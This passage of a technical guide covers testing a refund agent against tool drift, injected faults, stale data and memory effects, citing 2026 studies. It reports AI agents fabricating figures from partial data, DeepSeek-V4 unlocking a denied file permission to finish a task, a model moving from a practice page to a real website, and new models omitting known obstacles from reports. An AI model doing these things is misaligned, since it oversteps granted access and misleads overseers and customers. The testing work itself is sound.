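| BFCL-200 | 59.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

The specific error messages clearly matter. The card was more useful when included in the first prompt. Without any repair, accuracy under drift on BFCL-200 was 81% with the card and 64% without it. This result is an upper bound, because in these runs the method could use the benchmark's correct tool. Still, tidying the tool definitions before the model reads them takes little effort and is worth trying first.

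The harness runs a repair only when a call fails validation, which happened on 16% of DICE-300 tasks and 32% of BFCL-200 tasks. Repairs increased the number of tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge, by 33% on DICE-300 and 47% on BFCL-200. In a timed run on BFCL-200, a repair took 13 seconds, or about 3.5 seconds averaged over all tasks.

The evidence is limited, and most of it comes from small models in one family. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name even when asked again, and repair recovered only 1 of its 11 broken tasks. The researchers also designed the changes themselves. Of the 11 real changelog entries they checked from Notion and Stripe, six matched these changes directly, three were close to adding a tool, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment did not cover.

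For the refund agent, the most important limit of a validator is that it passes any call with the right form, even if the content is wrong. Only 2 of the 67 newly broken tasks across both sets ended in such a call. That rate is low partly because the edits never changed what a tool does, whereas real updates often do.

### Valid calls with wrong results

Many tools pass requests on to an API, the set of requests that one program accepts from another. When an API changes, someone has to repair the code that uses it, and language models increasingly do this work. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) tests how many faulty repairs get through a release check. Its 73 tasks cover 60 documented changes in Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. Some of these changes raise no error. For example, Python's `sum()` now returns a more accurate total for decimal numbers,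 which may no longer match the totals stored in a ledger.

For each task, the researchers listed every repair that could be built from a menu of documented code fragments, then ran them all. A check on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input written from the release note cut this to 6.5%, while the share of correct repairs that the check blocked stayed at 1%. The 41.0% figure depends on the menu, and a larger menu gave 27.8%, but the extra input helped with both.

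The extra input helped less against a stronger model's mistakes. When models wrote whole programs, it cut the share of wrong programs that were released from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for the stronger GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna rarely made errors, so its figures are rough, based on only 23 wrong programs.

The study tested code rather than tool calls, but the refund shop faces the same problem. Suppose that, according to a release note, the payment service now rounds refunds to whole dollars. The scenario with the $64 kettle passes both before and after the update, so detecting the change takes a refund such as $64.50. The expected result should come from running the old version, as it did in the study.

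A model can suggest the inputs. Three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, which saw the release note but not the program under repair, lowered the release rate to 7.0%. When the check kept only the inputs for which GPT-5.6-luna predicted that the old result still applied, the rate rose to 15.7%, because this filter often removed the inputs that revealed the change. An engineer should decide whether the old result still applies to each input.

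A tool call's effect can also change after the model writes it but before it runs. Kim and Kang give an example from GitHub's MCP server. If a request to create a repository omits the `private` field, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. If the model writes the call for 1.4.0 and a rollback sends it to 1.3.0, the code becomes public even though the call is valid and nobody altered it. In a separate test with GPT-5.6-sol, they changed a tool's default recipient while calls waited for permission, and all 12 calls went to the new recipient.

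The refund agent has such waits because staff must approve refunds over $100. Suppose `process_refund` has an optional `method` whose default changes over a weekend from the original card to store credit. A call written on Friday without a `method` and approved on Monday would then issue store credit instead of refunding the card. Stating `private: true` prevented the reversal on GitHub. The shop can likewise make `method` a required field so that the agent never relies on the default.

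### Benchmarks with changing tools

Longer tasks give a changed interface more opportunities to do harm. Liu and colleagues wrote 201 tasks for 123 MCP servers. Each task made about 26 tools available to the agent and took four or five calls. Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to keep the original functions working, then modified the servers' code one step at a time. It used 11 kinds of change drawn from real release histories, such as adding a tool, tightening an argument's requirements or rewriting a description. A judge scored how well each agent fulfilled its task from 1 to 10 on the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five.

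| | Original | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

Three models with nearly equal scores on the original servers thus performed very differently after the changes. As in the DICE-300 experiment, adding tools lowered scores the most (by 0.96 points), and removing them had little effect (a drop of 0.13). But rewriting a tool's description lowered scores by 0.81 points here, whereas description edits hardly mattered on DICE-300. Task length probably explains the difference. Errors in planning and in interpreting results rose by about a third, while wrong tool choices and malformed calls did not become much more common.

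In one train-booking task, the original agent searched for tickets between two cities by name and got a perfect score. A new tool description then mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. With that description, the agent looked up codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues ran the same three models on 50 older releases of real servers, the models scored 4% to 12% lower than on the current releases. Part of the loss in both tests may therefore come from using tasks written for one version on another, rather than from newer tools being harder to use.

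ToolDriftBench, cited in *Accepted but Wrong*, measures how much task success falls when tools are added, renamed or deprecated. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) includes interface drift and limits steps, calls and retries, so an agent cannot pass by guessing until something works. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) introduces DriftBench for skills, the stored procedures that agents reuse. It covers eight kinds of change, including API migration and deprecation, and adds harmless edits to identify detectors that flag every change.

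### Comparing interface versions

The shop should save the full text of every tool definition with each release of the agent, and compare it with the current text at every build and whenever a server announces a change. Libraries can automate part of this. For example, ai-tool-guard stores a fingerprint of each schema and can stop a release when a schema has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

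A tool update can let an agent do more than before and still pass engineers' usual check for backward compatibility, which is whether every old call still works. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, a server whose tools include one that executes commands. The update added an optional `shell` argument, which let the agent choose the program that would interpret its commands. All old calls still worked, but a rule written for one interpreter no longer controlled what could run.

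They propose a stricter test. Let S be the old schema and S′ the new one, and let K be the arguments that decide what a tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf it acts or how it runs. Write π_K[S] for the combinations of values that S allows for those arguments. The change gives the agent no new authority visible in the schema if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

Adding an optional `destination_account` parameter to `process_refund` would be backward compatible but would fail this test, because the agent could then send money to accounts it couldn't before.

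Ameur and colleagues tested several rules for when a schema change should require approval, using 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers. Of 1,197 schema changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those allowed some new value or field. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority, most of them in two packages. Asking for approval at every schema change would have taken 1,197 approvals, and asking only when old calls break would have taken 617. Their own rule, with every argument treated as important, needed 645, only 28 more than asking when old calls break, and it also catches the widened arguments. None of the eight MCP clients and scanners they surveyed was known to ask users again after such a widening, although they could not determine this for two of them.

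### Contract tests

No comparison of schemas can reveal a change behind an identical schema. For that, the shop needs contract tests, which call a tool with fixed inputs and compare the result with what the agent relies on. Pan (2026), in *Tool Manifest Lies*, gives the example of a description that promises a `user_id` while the service has started to return `account_id`. The model goes on using `user_id`, and no error appears. Contract tests need no language model, so the shop can afford to run them every night against its suppliers' test systems:

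- `get_order` returns a price of 64 and the currency USD for a known test order.
- `process_refund` moves exactly $64.50 when asked to, and pays it to the original card.
- A second refund for the same order fails.
- `fetch_policy` returns the current refund window.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, did something similar with 59 real tools, sending each the same inputs repeatedly over eleven weeks. They ignored values that always vary, such as timestamps. Seven tools changed their responses although their version numbers stayed the same, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. The method detects only changes that affect the responses to its inputs. In a related experiment, two altered tools always passed because they gave the original response to every stored input. Inputs taken from release notes reduce the risk of missing such changes.

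### Rerunning scenarios and releasing

A renamed field mainly affects the scenarios that call the tool. A new tool or description can affect any scenario, because the model reads the whole tool list each time, so the shop should rerun every scenario. It should test the old and new interfaces several times each with the same model, harness and memory. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found that stored notes can also change tool arguments, so a difference in memory could be mistaken for an effect of the new interface.

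A new tool also needs its own test scenarios. For `adjust_order_balance`, these could include a customer who wants cash back and another who asks for credit. If the agent starts to confuse the two tools, the simplest fix may be to hide the new one. After a rename, engineers should search the system prompt and examples for the old name.

The shop should finish or cancel every call that is waiting for approval before it switches to the new version or rolls back. A rollback caused the reversal in the GitHub example. During a gradual release, each conversation should stay on one version. This routing removed the mismatch when Kim and Kang ran old and new GitHub servers side by side.

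### When pinning a version is enough

Pinning a tool means fixing its exact version. This is enough if the shop runs the tool itself and also pins the software it depends on, and if the tool doesn't rely on an outside service. For example, a small program that counts the days since delivery could stay pinned for years.

`process_refund` is different because another company's service moves the money. Most tools probably depend on a separate service in the same way. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers in which 89% relied at least partly on an existing web API. Pinning such a server keeps the code that passes on the request from changing, but the service behind it can still change.

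Pinning a tool to one version also preserves that version's faults. Kim and Kang found that a caller could use a crafted argument to create a file through the November 2025 release of a reference server for Git, the version control system. The December release rejected the same call, although the relevant interface text was identical in both releases.

A strict pin can block calls that would have been safe. Kim and Kang tested six pending calls during a version change. Under the new version, three would still have had a private effect and three would have had a public one. Exact pinning blocked all six, while approving the new version for everything let all six through. Their method, which checks each call against the known effects of the new version, completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. But it relies on a reviewed analysis of the tool's source code, which the shop is unlikely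 to have for a payment company's service. For refunds, the shop can accept the strict pin and have the agent write any blocked call again, with a new approval.

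## Testing an agent against failing tools

A tool can also break without any change to its interface. For example, the payment service might go down for ten minutes, or the order database might return only half of a customer's orders. Fault injection deliberately makes tools or services fail in a controlled, repeatable way, so a team can see how the agent handles a breakdown before customers encounter one.

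The method of causing faults on purpose comes from dependability engineering, where many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes early tools that imitated hardware faults in processors and memory, and later ones that made reads, writes and network messages fail in distributed software. Some companies also disrupt their own live systems to check that they keep working, a practice called chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces to Netflix.

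Engineers in this field distinguish a failure, which is behaviour that departs from what the user of a service expects, from the fault that caused it. One component's failure is then a fault for the next. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. The refund agent receives no reply whether a server has crashed or a cable has been cut, so testers can imitate both faults by withholding the reply.

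The injector is a small program between the harness and the tools. When the refund agent calls `get_order`, the injector reads the call, then passes on the real result, alters it or withholds it, and logs what it did. Neither the agent nor the tool needs any changes.

### What fails and for how long

The tester first chooses what the agent receives from the failing tool. The last column of this table shows how common each kind was among the failures that Iannillo and colleagues found in bug reports.

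| What the agent receives | On the refund agent | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | `get_order` returns "access denied" | 71.2% |
| Malformed result | The price arrives as a word where the schema requires a number | 4.0% |
| Plausible wrong value | The price is $46 instead of $64 | 15.1% |
| Delay | `fetch_policy` answers after 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| No reply | `process_refund` never answers | 8.2% |

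A plausible wrong value is a silent fault, because it looks valid and raises no error.

Testers also choose how long the fault lasts. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone outside the conversation fixes it. A transient fault clears by itself after a short time, and an intermittent one comes and goes in bursts. The duration determines what the agent should do, since retrying works after a transient timeout but not after a password has been revoked. The agent often cannot tell from the first error which kind of fault it is, because "service unavailable" may refer to an outage of two seconds or two days.

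### From bug reports to 1,350 runs

Testers who invent their own faults may pick ones that rarely happen. Iannillo and colleagues tried to avoid this with MCP-Injector, which injects faults into MCP tools in a mix based on real incidents. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and code proposals from each. They combined each issue or proposal with its comments into a thread, then filtered the resulting 103,166 threads down to 57,240.

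GPT-4o then labelled each thread by what had failed and for how long. Most threads (42,411) described no failure. GPT-4o could assign both labels to 13,824 threads, and the injector picks each combination of labels with a probability equal to its share of those threads. Permanent explicit errors make up 65.6% of this fault profile.

The experiment used 25 multi-step tasks, each with the tools of one MCP server. Two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, worked on them in three ready-made harnesses. Every combination of task, model and harness ran three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector passing everything on unchanged, and with the injector adding faults. This gave 1,350 runs in total. Comparing the first two conditions showed that the injector itself had no significant effect on the agents. A judge scored each finished run from 0 to 10, and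 unfinished runs counted as 0.

Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23, a drop of 60%, but between 88% and 97% of the fault runs still finished, depending on the model and harness. A team that tracked only completion would have noticed few problems. In 55 of the 450 fault runs, no fault actually occurred, about half the time because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs, the drop is 67%.

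The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96), although the estimate is too rough to rule out a modest difference. It also finished fewer of the runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%. About half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance. When the larger model did finish, its answers scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26). Two models from one family are too few to show whether larger models cope better in general.

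The choice of harness may matter more. Agents in LangChain lost about 4.3 points. Compared with LangChain, agents lost 0.9 points more in the harness from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the task format (p = 0.048), and 0.8 points more in OpenAI's Agents SDK (p = 0.074). Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It is weak because they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The MCP-Bench harness also makes more tool calls, so its agents met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 in LangChain and 1.8 in the Agents SDK.

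### Why GitHub reports contain so many permanent faults

Developers have more reason to report a tool that fails every time than a call that times out once and then works, and they can tell the maintainers how to reproduce the repeated failure. Issues on GitHub therefore over-represent permanent faults, which make up 91.3% of the profile, while transient ones make up 0.75%. For this reason, Iannillo and colleagues treat the profile as a stress test and do not claim that it gives the failure rates of working systems.

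The design strengthened the bias because once the injector had picked a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to any tool. Only nine of the 1,905 faults it injected were transient or intermittent, so retrying or switching to another tool could almost never succeed. The 60% drop therefore describes agents whose tools stay broken for the whole task. It does not predict how an agent would perform with occasional faults, such as a shop's payment service that fails briefly once an hour.

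The scoring also counts some good behaviour as failure. One agent said it could not reach the map search and offered another approach, and it received 0 on every measure. Another did unit conversions from memory without calling its tools and received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. For a refund, the first response is clearly better, because an agent cannot issue a refund without its tools.

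### ReliabilityBench and faults that clear

ReliabilityBench is much closer to a service that fails occasionally. Gupta wrote 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and code checks the final state of each. A fault level sets the chance that a tool call goes wrong. This chance is slightly lower than the level's name suggests, at 7.5% for level 0.1 and 17.5% for level 0.2. At level 0.2, half of the faults are timeouts and temporary rate limits, which a retry can overcome. The rest are truncated replies, changed formats and outdated data.

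The tests covered Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, in two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures. The tests comprised 1,280 runs, including some in which the task was also reworded. Faults at level 0.2 reduced success by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

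Gupta also injected one kind of fault at a time and concluded that rate limits do the most harm. The agent succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits, 97.5% with truncated replies and 98.75% with timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by only four runs. The ranking is therefore a guess worth checking on the shop's own agent.

The difference between a 60% drop and a 10% drop is probably due more to the faults than to the agents, though the tasks and scoring also differ. The shop can tell which experiment is closer to its own situation by counting how many calls in its tool logs fail and how many of those succeed on a second attempt.

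### Faults add up over a task

A fault rate per call sounds smaller than it is, because an agent makes many calls. If each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fault in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each tool call has a 10% chance of a fault, a ten-call task has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one. A simple refund takes five calls.

| Faults per call | Refund with 5 calls | Task with 10 calls |
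|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 7.5% (ReliabilityBench level 0.1) | 32% | 54% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 17.5% (ReliabilityBench level 0.2) | 62% | 85% |

The first row also shows the effect of one retry. If a call and its retry each fail independently 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time, and the share of ten-call tasks in trouble falls from 65% to 10%. But real faults tend to cluster. During an outage the retry also fails, so fewer customers have trouble, but it lasts longer. The shop should inject both isolated faults and ten-minute outages.

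A short delay in one call can also delay the whole run by much longer. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a single model call by one second. In a demonstration with two agents, the run took about one second longer. In ChatDev, where many agents write software together, it took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median of 14. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because a run that happened to take a minute longer would look as if the injected delay had grown sixtyfold. A team that injects a delay should still time the whole task, not only the slowed call.

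### Plausible wrong values

A retry helps only if the agent or the harness detects a fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often agents do, using six models on 24 multi-step tasks for a total of 1,920 trials. In the trials with faults, one tool call went wrong. The tool either reported an error or returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list missing one entry.

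Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. Some of the reports in the wrong-value trials would therefore have occurred even if the value had been correct. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent wrote something about it, so agents may have noticed more problems than they reported.

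Most wrong values had little effect on the final state in these tasks. Even without faults, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and with a wrong value the figure was 60.4%. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. Kraishan attributes the small effect of wrong values to agents often reading a value and passing it on to the user without writing it anywhere. The refund agent differs because it reads a price from `get_order` and then pays that amount.

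An agent may also do worse with half of the data than with none. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They sorted the 2,100 runs with faults by the final answer:

| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
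| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Here "fabricated" means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. One agent read half of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the full table added up to $48,750. In another experiment, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool call fail at the same point in each run and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned a refusal.

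*AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents the same faulty tool responses, and all five did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census, three agents presented the old figure as current, while the other two noticed the year in the result. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that 20.7% of failures in systems of cooperating agents gave no immediate warning. Among failures caused by incomplete messages, the share was 76.2%.

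The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning helps agents handle tool faults. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often, but they changed their next action more often and recovered equally often. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action, however, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Both results can be right, because Kraishan compared different models and looked at what they wrote about a fault, while Kaynar and colleagues changed one setting and looked at the final answer.

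Asking the agent to be careful did not solve the problem in either study. Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they flagged 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission. With truncated data, where an agent may not notice the gap and so can't report it, fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

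Code can detect some of the problems that failing tools cause. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checks whether the figures in an answer appear in the tool results, recalculates totals, and sends the agent a correction if something does not match. They also had a second language model watch the run after any error. Together, the two checks raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication to 10.8%. When the data was truncated, fabrication fell only to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

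Detecting plausible but wrong tool output requires a second source to check it against. For example, a shop's order service could return the number of orders along with the list, so that the harness can check that the list is complete. The harness could also compare the price from `get_order` with what the customer paid, and check the date on every policy document. Testers should also check whether the agent could have noticed the fault. If nothing else in the conversation mentions the price, no agent can know that $46 should be $64, so the scenario tests only the harness.

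### A refund that succeeds but times out

The fault that costs the shop the most may be one in which the tool completed its task. Suppose the harness waits 30 seconds for each reply.

1. The model asks for `process_refund` with order number 8841 and the amount $64.
2. The payment service moves $64, but its reply gets lost on the way back.
3. After 30 seconds, the harness tells the model that the call timed out.

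The model would have received the same message if the request had never reached the payment service. What it does next can be right in one case and wrong in the other:

| Next step | If the money has moved | If the request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Send a new request | The customer gets $128 | The customer gets $64 |
| Say that the refund failed | The message is false, and staff may pay again | The message is true |
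| Say that the refund succeeded | The message is true | The customer waits for money that will not come |
| Repeat the request with the same idempotency key | The customer gets $64 | The customer gets $64 |

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Payments normally aren't, so many services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without making another payment. The shop has to confirm that its payment company supports these keys, because a service that ignores them could process the same payment twice.

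*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measures how much protection each safeguard gives. Xu recorded 96 model responses that asked for actions such as updating a support ticket, then replayed them through several versions of a harness, interrupting it at chosen moments. Xu used a separate record at the receiving system to count the actions that had actually taken effect.

In the trials where a reply was lost or late, three simpler harnesses repeated the action in 66 of 100 cases. In the other 34, the system rejected the second request because it allowed the action only from a certain starting state. The shop's contract test checks whether its payment service also rejects a second refund on the same order.

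Xu's full harness repeated no actions in 100 trials. It records each action before starting it and attaches a stable key. After an interruption, it queries the receiving system to find out what happened, a step called reconciliation. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, the harness still repeated no actions, but in every observed trial it could no longer determine whether the action had taken place. The kettle customer would have received $64 exactly once, but the agent could not have told them whether the payment had gone through.

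Even a lookup can mislead if it comes too soon, because the payment service may show no refund while the request is still in a queue. Any new attempt after the lookup should therefore carry the original key.

The full harness handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On the slower of two test machines, that was three per second, which is plenty for a shop's refunds. The full harness also did not mark an action as complete until it had stored proof. When Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, and a shop would need staff to clear that backlog.

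The lost-reply trials used only 12 constructed cases, and Xu wrote both the receiving system and the harness. No model took part, so the trials don't measure how often a model would retry. Kraishan has some evidence on this. After a timeout, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in 21.4% of trials, but only 1.1% of trials contained three identical calls, because models usually changed something in the arguments.

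A key computed from the exact text of a call could miss a retry that the model has reworded. The harness should build the key from the order number and the item, without input from the model. The key then stays the same if the customer comes back in a new conversation an hour later. The harness should also limit retries in one place. If it tries each call three times and the model makes the call three times, the payment service receives nine requests.

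### Recovering, stopping and reporting

The best response to a fault is to finish the task correctly by permitted means. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that identifies the likely cause of a failure before choosing a remedy. It retries after a timeout, repairs a malformed argument, fetches stale documents again, or hands the case to a person, and it limits the number of recovery attempts. With one attempt per task, it completed 94.0% of 100 test tasks, compared with 85.3% for a harness that always retried. The test somewhat favoured it because the tools were simulated and the faults were of types it was designed to recognise.

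In the MCP-Injector case studies, agents treated nearly every failure as temporary and retried with slightly different arguments. One agent noted that all three of its tools had denied access and that it could stop, but it continued until it ran out of turns. A limit in the harness is more dependable than the model's judgement about when to stop.

An agent can also get around a failure by doing something it shouldn't. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction for tasks with a locked file, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it unlocked the file itself. The researchers counted this as success. In a shop, somebody may have denied the permission on purpose, and an agent that grants itself access to the payment system has failed even if the right customer gets $64. Some of the accidents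 Anthropic reported in October began in a similar way, when a practice page did not open and the model went to the real website.

When no permitted route remains, the agent should stop before it does anything irreversible, leave the case in a state that staff can pick up, and report what it could not do. Some very recent models are weak at this reporting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Their safety documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

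Unlike with truncated data, the model here has noticed the obstacle, so an instruction can help. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. It also gives developers suggested prompts that tell the model to stop and ask when it is blocked, and to check in before irreversible actions, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The refund agent's prompt could add that after any payment error, the agent must say whether the money has moved, or that it does not know.

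The pass rule for each scenario should spell out which response counts as good:

| Injected fault | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|
| `get_order` times out once | Retry and pay $64 once |
| `process_refund` denies access every time | Pay nothing, open an escalation and tell the customer that the refund is still outstanding |
| `process_refund` pays and then times out | Leave exactly one payment of $64 and never say that the refund failed |
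| `get_order` returns $46, but the customer has written that the kettle cost $64 | Resolve the difference or escalate before paying |

An agent that escalates after a single timeout does no harm but makes work for staff, so the report should list needless escalations separately from false statements. Kaynar and colleagues found that simple categories also make grading more reliable. Two judges agreed on 94% of runs when they sorted answers into correct, fabricated and honest failure, but on 67% when they had to name the behaviour behind each failure, such as drifting from the goal or looping.

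Finally, testers have to confirm that each fault occurred. In Kraishan's study, 226 of the 1,536 planned faults never took effect, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, truncation changed nothing in 84 of 307 runs, for instance because the result had only one row. Such a run looks as if the agent succeeded despite a fault, although it met none. The injector's log identifies these runs, and the shop should report them separately. It should also run every scenario several times without faults for comparison.

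## Testing for changes in data, memory and long sessions

Even when all its tools work, an agent can start to fail if customers' requests change, its documents go out of date, or a conversation runs so long that early instructions lose their effect. A team can simulate all of these changes before release, mostly with recorded requests and a few altered documents.

### Five ways to shift the data

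| Shift | On the refund agent | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight recorded request types | Disputed refunds rise from 10% to 40% of the test set | Data drift |
| Hold out later dates | Engineers tune the prompt on requests from January to April, then test on May and June | Data drift, plus concept drift if the policy changed after April |
| Alter formats | Delivery dates in the order documents switch from month-first to day-first | Data drift |
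| Make records stale or contradictory | `get_order` shows no refund, but the payment records show one from yesterday | Data drift |
| Change the policy and keep the old text | The refund window falls from 30 days to 14, and `fetch_policy` can return either version | Concept drift, plus data drift in the documents |

A small change in format can reverse an agent's decision. Suppose today is June 20 and the delivery date is written as 05/06. If that means June 5, the kettle arrived 15 days ago and the customer is owed a refund under the 30-day policy. An agent that reads the date as May 6 counts 45 days and refuses the refund.

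Testing the agent on held-out requests from later dates shows whether it can handle requests its engineers had not seen when they wrote the prompt. The answer key has to follow the policy in force on the date of each request. A drop in the score is hard to explain because the product range, the customers and the rules may all have changed since April, whereas the other four shifts change one thing at a time.

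### Reweighting the mix of requests

Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of simple refunds and 70% of disputed ones. If the mix moves from 90/10 to 60/40, its average falls by 7.5 points:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

The agent is as good as before. The average can also rise when the agent gets worse. If the mix returns to 90/10 while success on both types falls by 5 points, the average rises from 85% to 87.5%. The shop should therefore compare versions on each type separately, or at a fixed mix, and use production monitoring to measure how far the real mix has moved.

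A random sample of 200 requests drawn from the old mix would contain only about 20 disputes. After reweighting to 60/40, the average would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 4.2 points. Testing 100 requests of each type and then applying the weights reduces the standard error to 2.3 points with the same number of runs.

The calculation assumes that new disputes resemble old ones. If a bad batch of kettles starts burning people, the resulting disputes will involve questions that none of the recorded ones did, and the shop will need new scenarios for them.

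### An old policy that search can still find

An expired policy often matches a customer's question as well as the current one does. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, points out that the difficulty in searching large stores is to return the most useful records and not merely the most similar. To test this, the shop can cut the window to 14 days, send a request on day 20, and vary only what `fetch_policy` returns:

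- With only the new policy, the agent should refuse. If it doesn't, it has trouble applying the rule.
- With both policies, undated, it should escalate, since nothing tells it which one applies.
- With both policies and their dates, it should refuse.
- With only the old policy, a wrong refund is a fault in how the shop updates its documents.

Each version also needs a twin request on day 10, which both policies allow.

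The rules can also change in the middle of a conversation. *StateWise* (2026) tests this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model, in 240 conversations. The share of current rules that the model followed fell from 89% at the first turn to 65% at the eighth, and it still obeyed withdrawn rules in 11% of the turns after a change. Asking it to write out the current rules before each answer made the results worse, because its list almost never matched the real one. Larger models probably track the rules better, but code in the harness can keep the list without relying on any model.

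### How stored memory changes a tool call

Deleting an old policy document may not be enough if the agent has also stored the rule in its memory. Du describes memory as a loop:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The action aₜ depends on the input xₜ, the goals gₜ and whatever the agent retrieves (R) from its memory Mₜ. The update U then writes to memory, using the action, its result oₜ and any reward signal rₜ. One bad note can therefore affect many later actions, which may produce more bad notes. Du's example is a support agent that handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into a general rule about who qualifies for a replacement. If the refund agent had done this under the 30-day policy, its note would remain in memory after the policy ended. A test of a policy change should include a memory filled before the change.

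*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* examines a stranger effect, in which personal preferences influence tasks they have nothing to do with. In one of its 105 scenarios, a user who likes to skim novels asks for a large merge of product catalogues. The agent should run a comprehensive validation but may choose a quick one. Each model received no memories, neutral memories or biased ones, five times each. The researchers then counted how many of the tool's critical parameters changed from their value without memories to a worse one:

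r = (critical parameters that got worse) / (all critical parameters)

The effect of the bias is r with biased memories minus r with neutral ones, which removes the effect of having more text. Across eight models, r was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones.

These rates describe a worst case. A language model revised each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the memories sometimes shared words with the tool's options. Swapping in memories written for other scenarios reduced the effect from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4 but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each scenario also had only one turn and one tool.

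The effect persisted with three widely used memory frameworks. They often stored a person's preference as a general instruction, without the context in which the person had expressed it. If a refund customer once joked about not minding slow deliveries, a framework might store "does not mind waiting". If `escalate_to_human` has a priority setting, the agent could then mark the customer's complaint about a burn as low priority.

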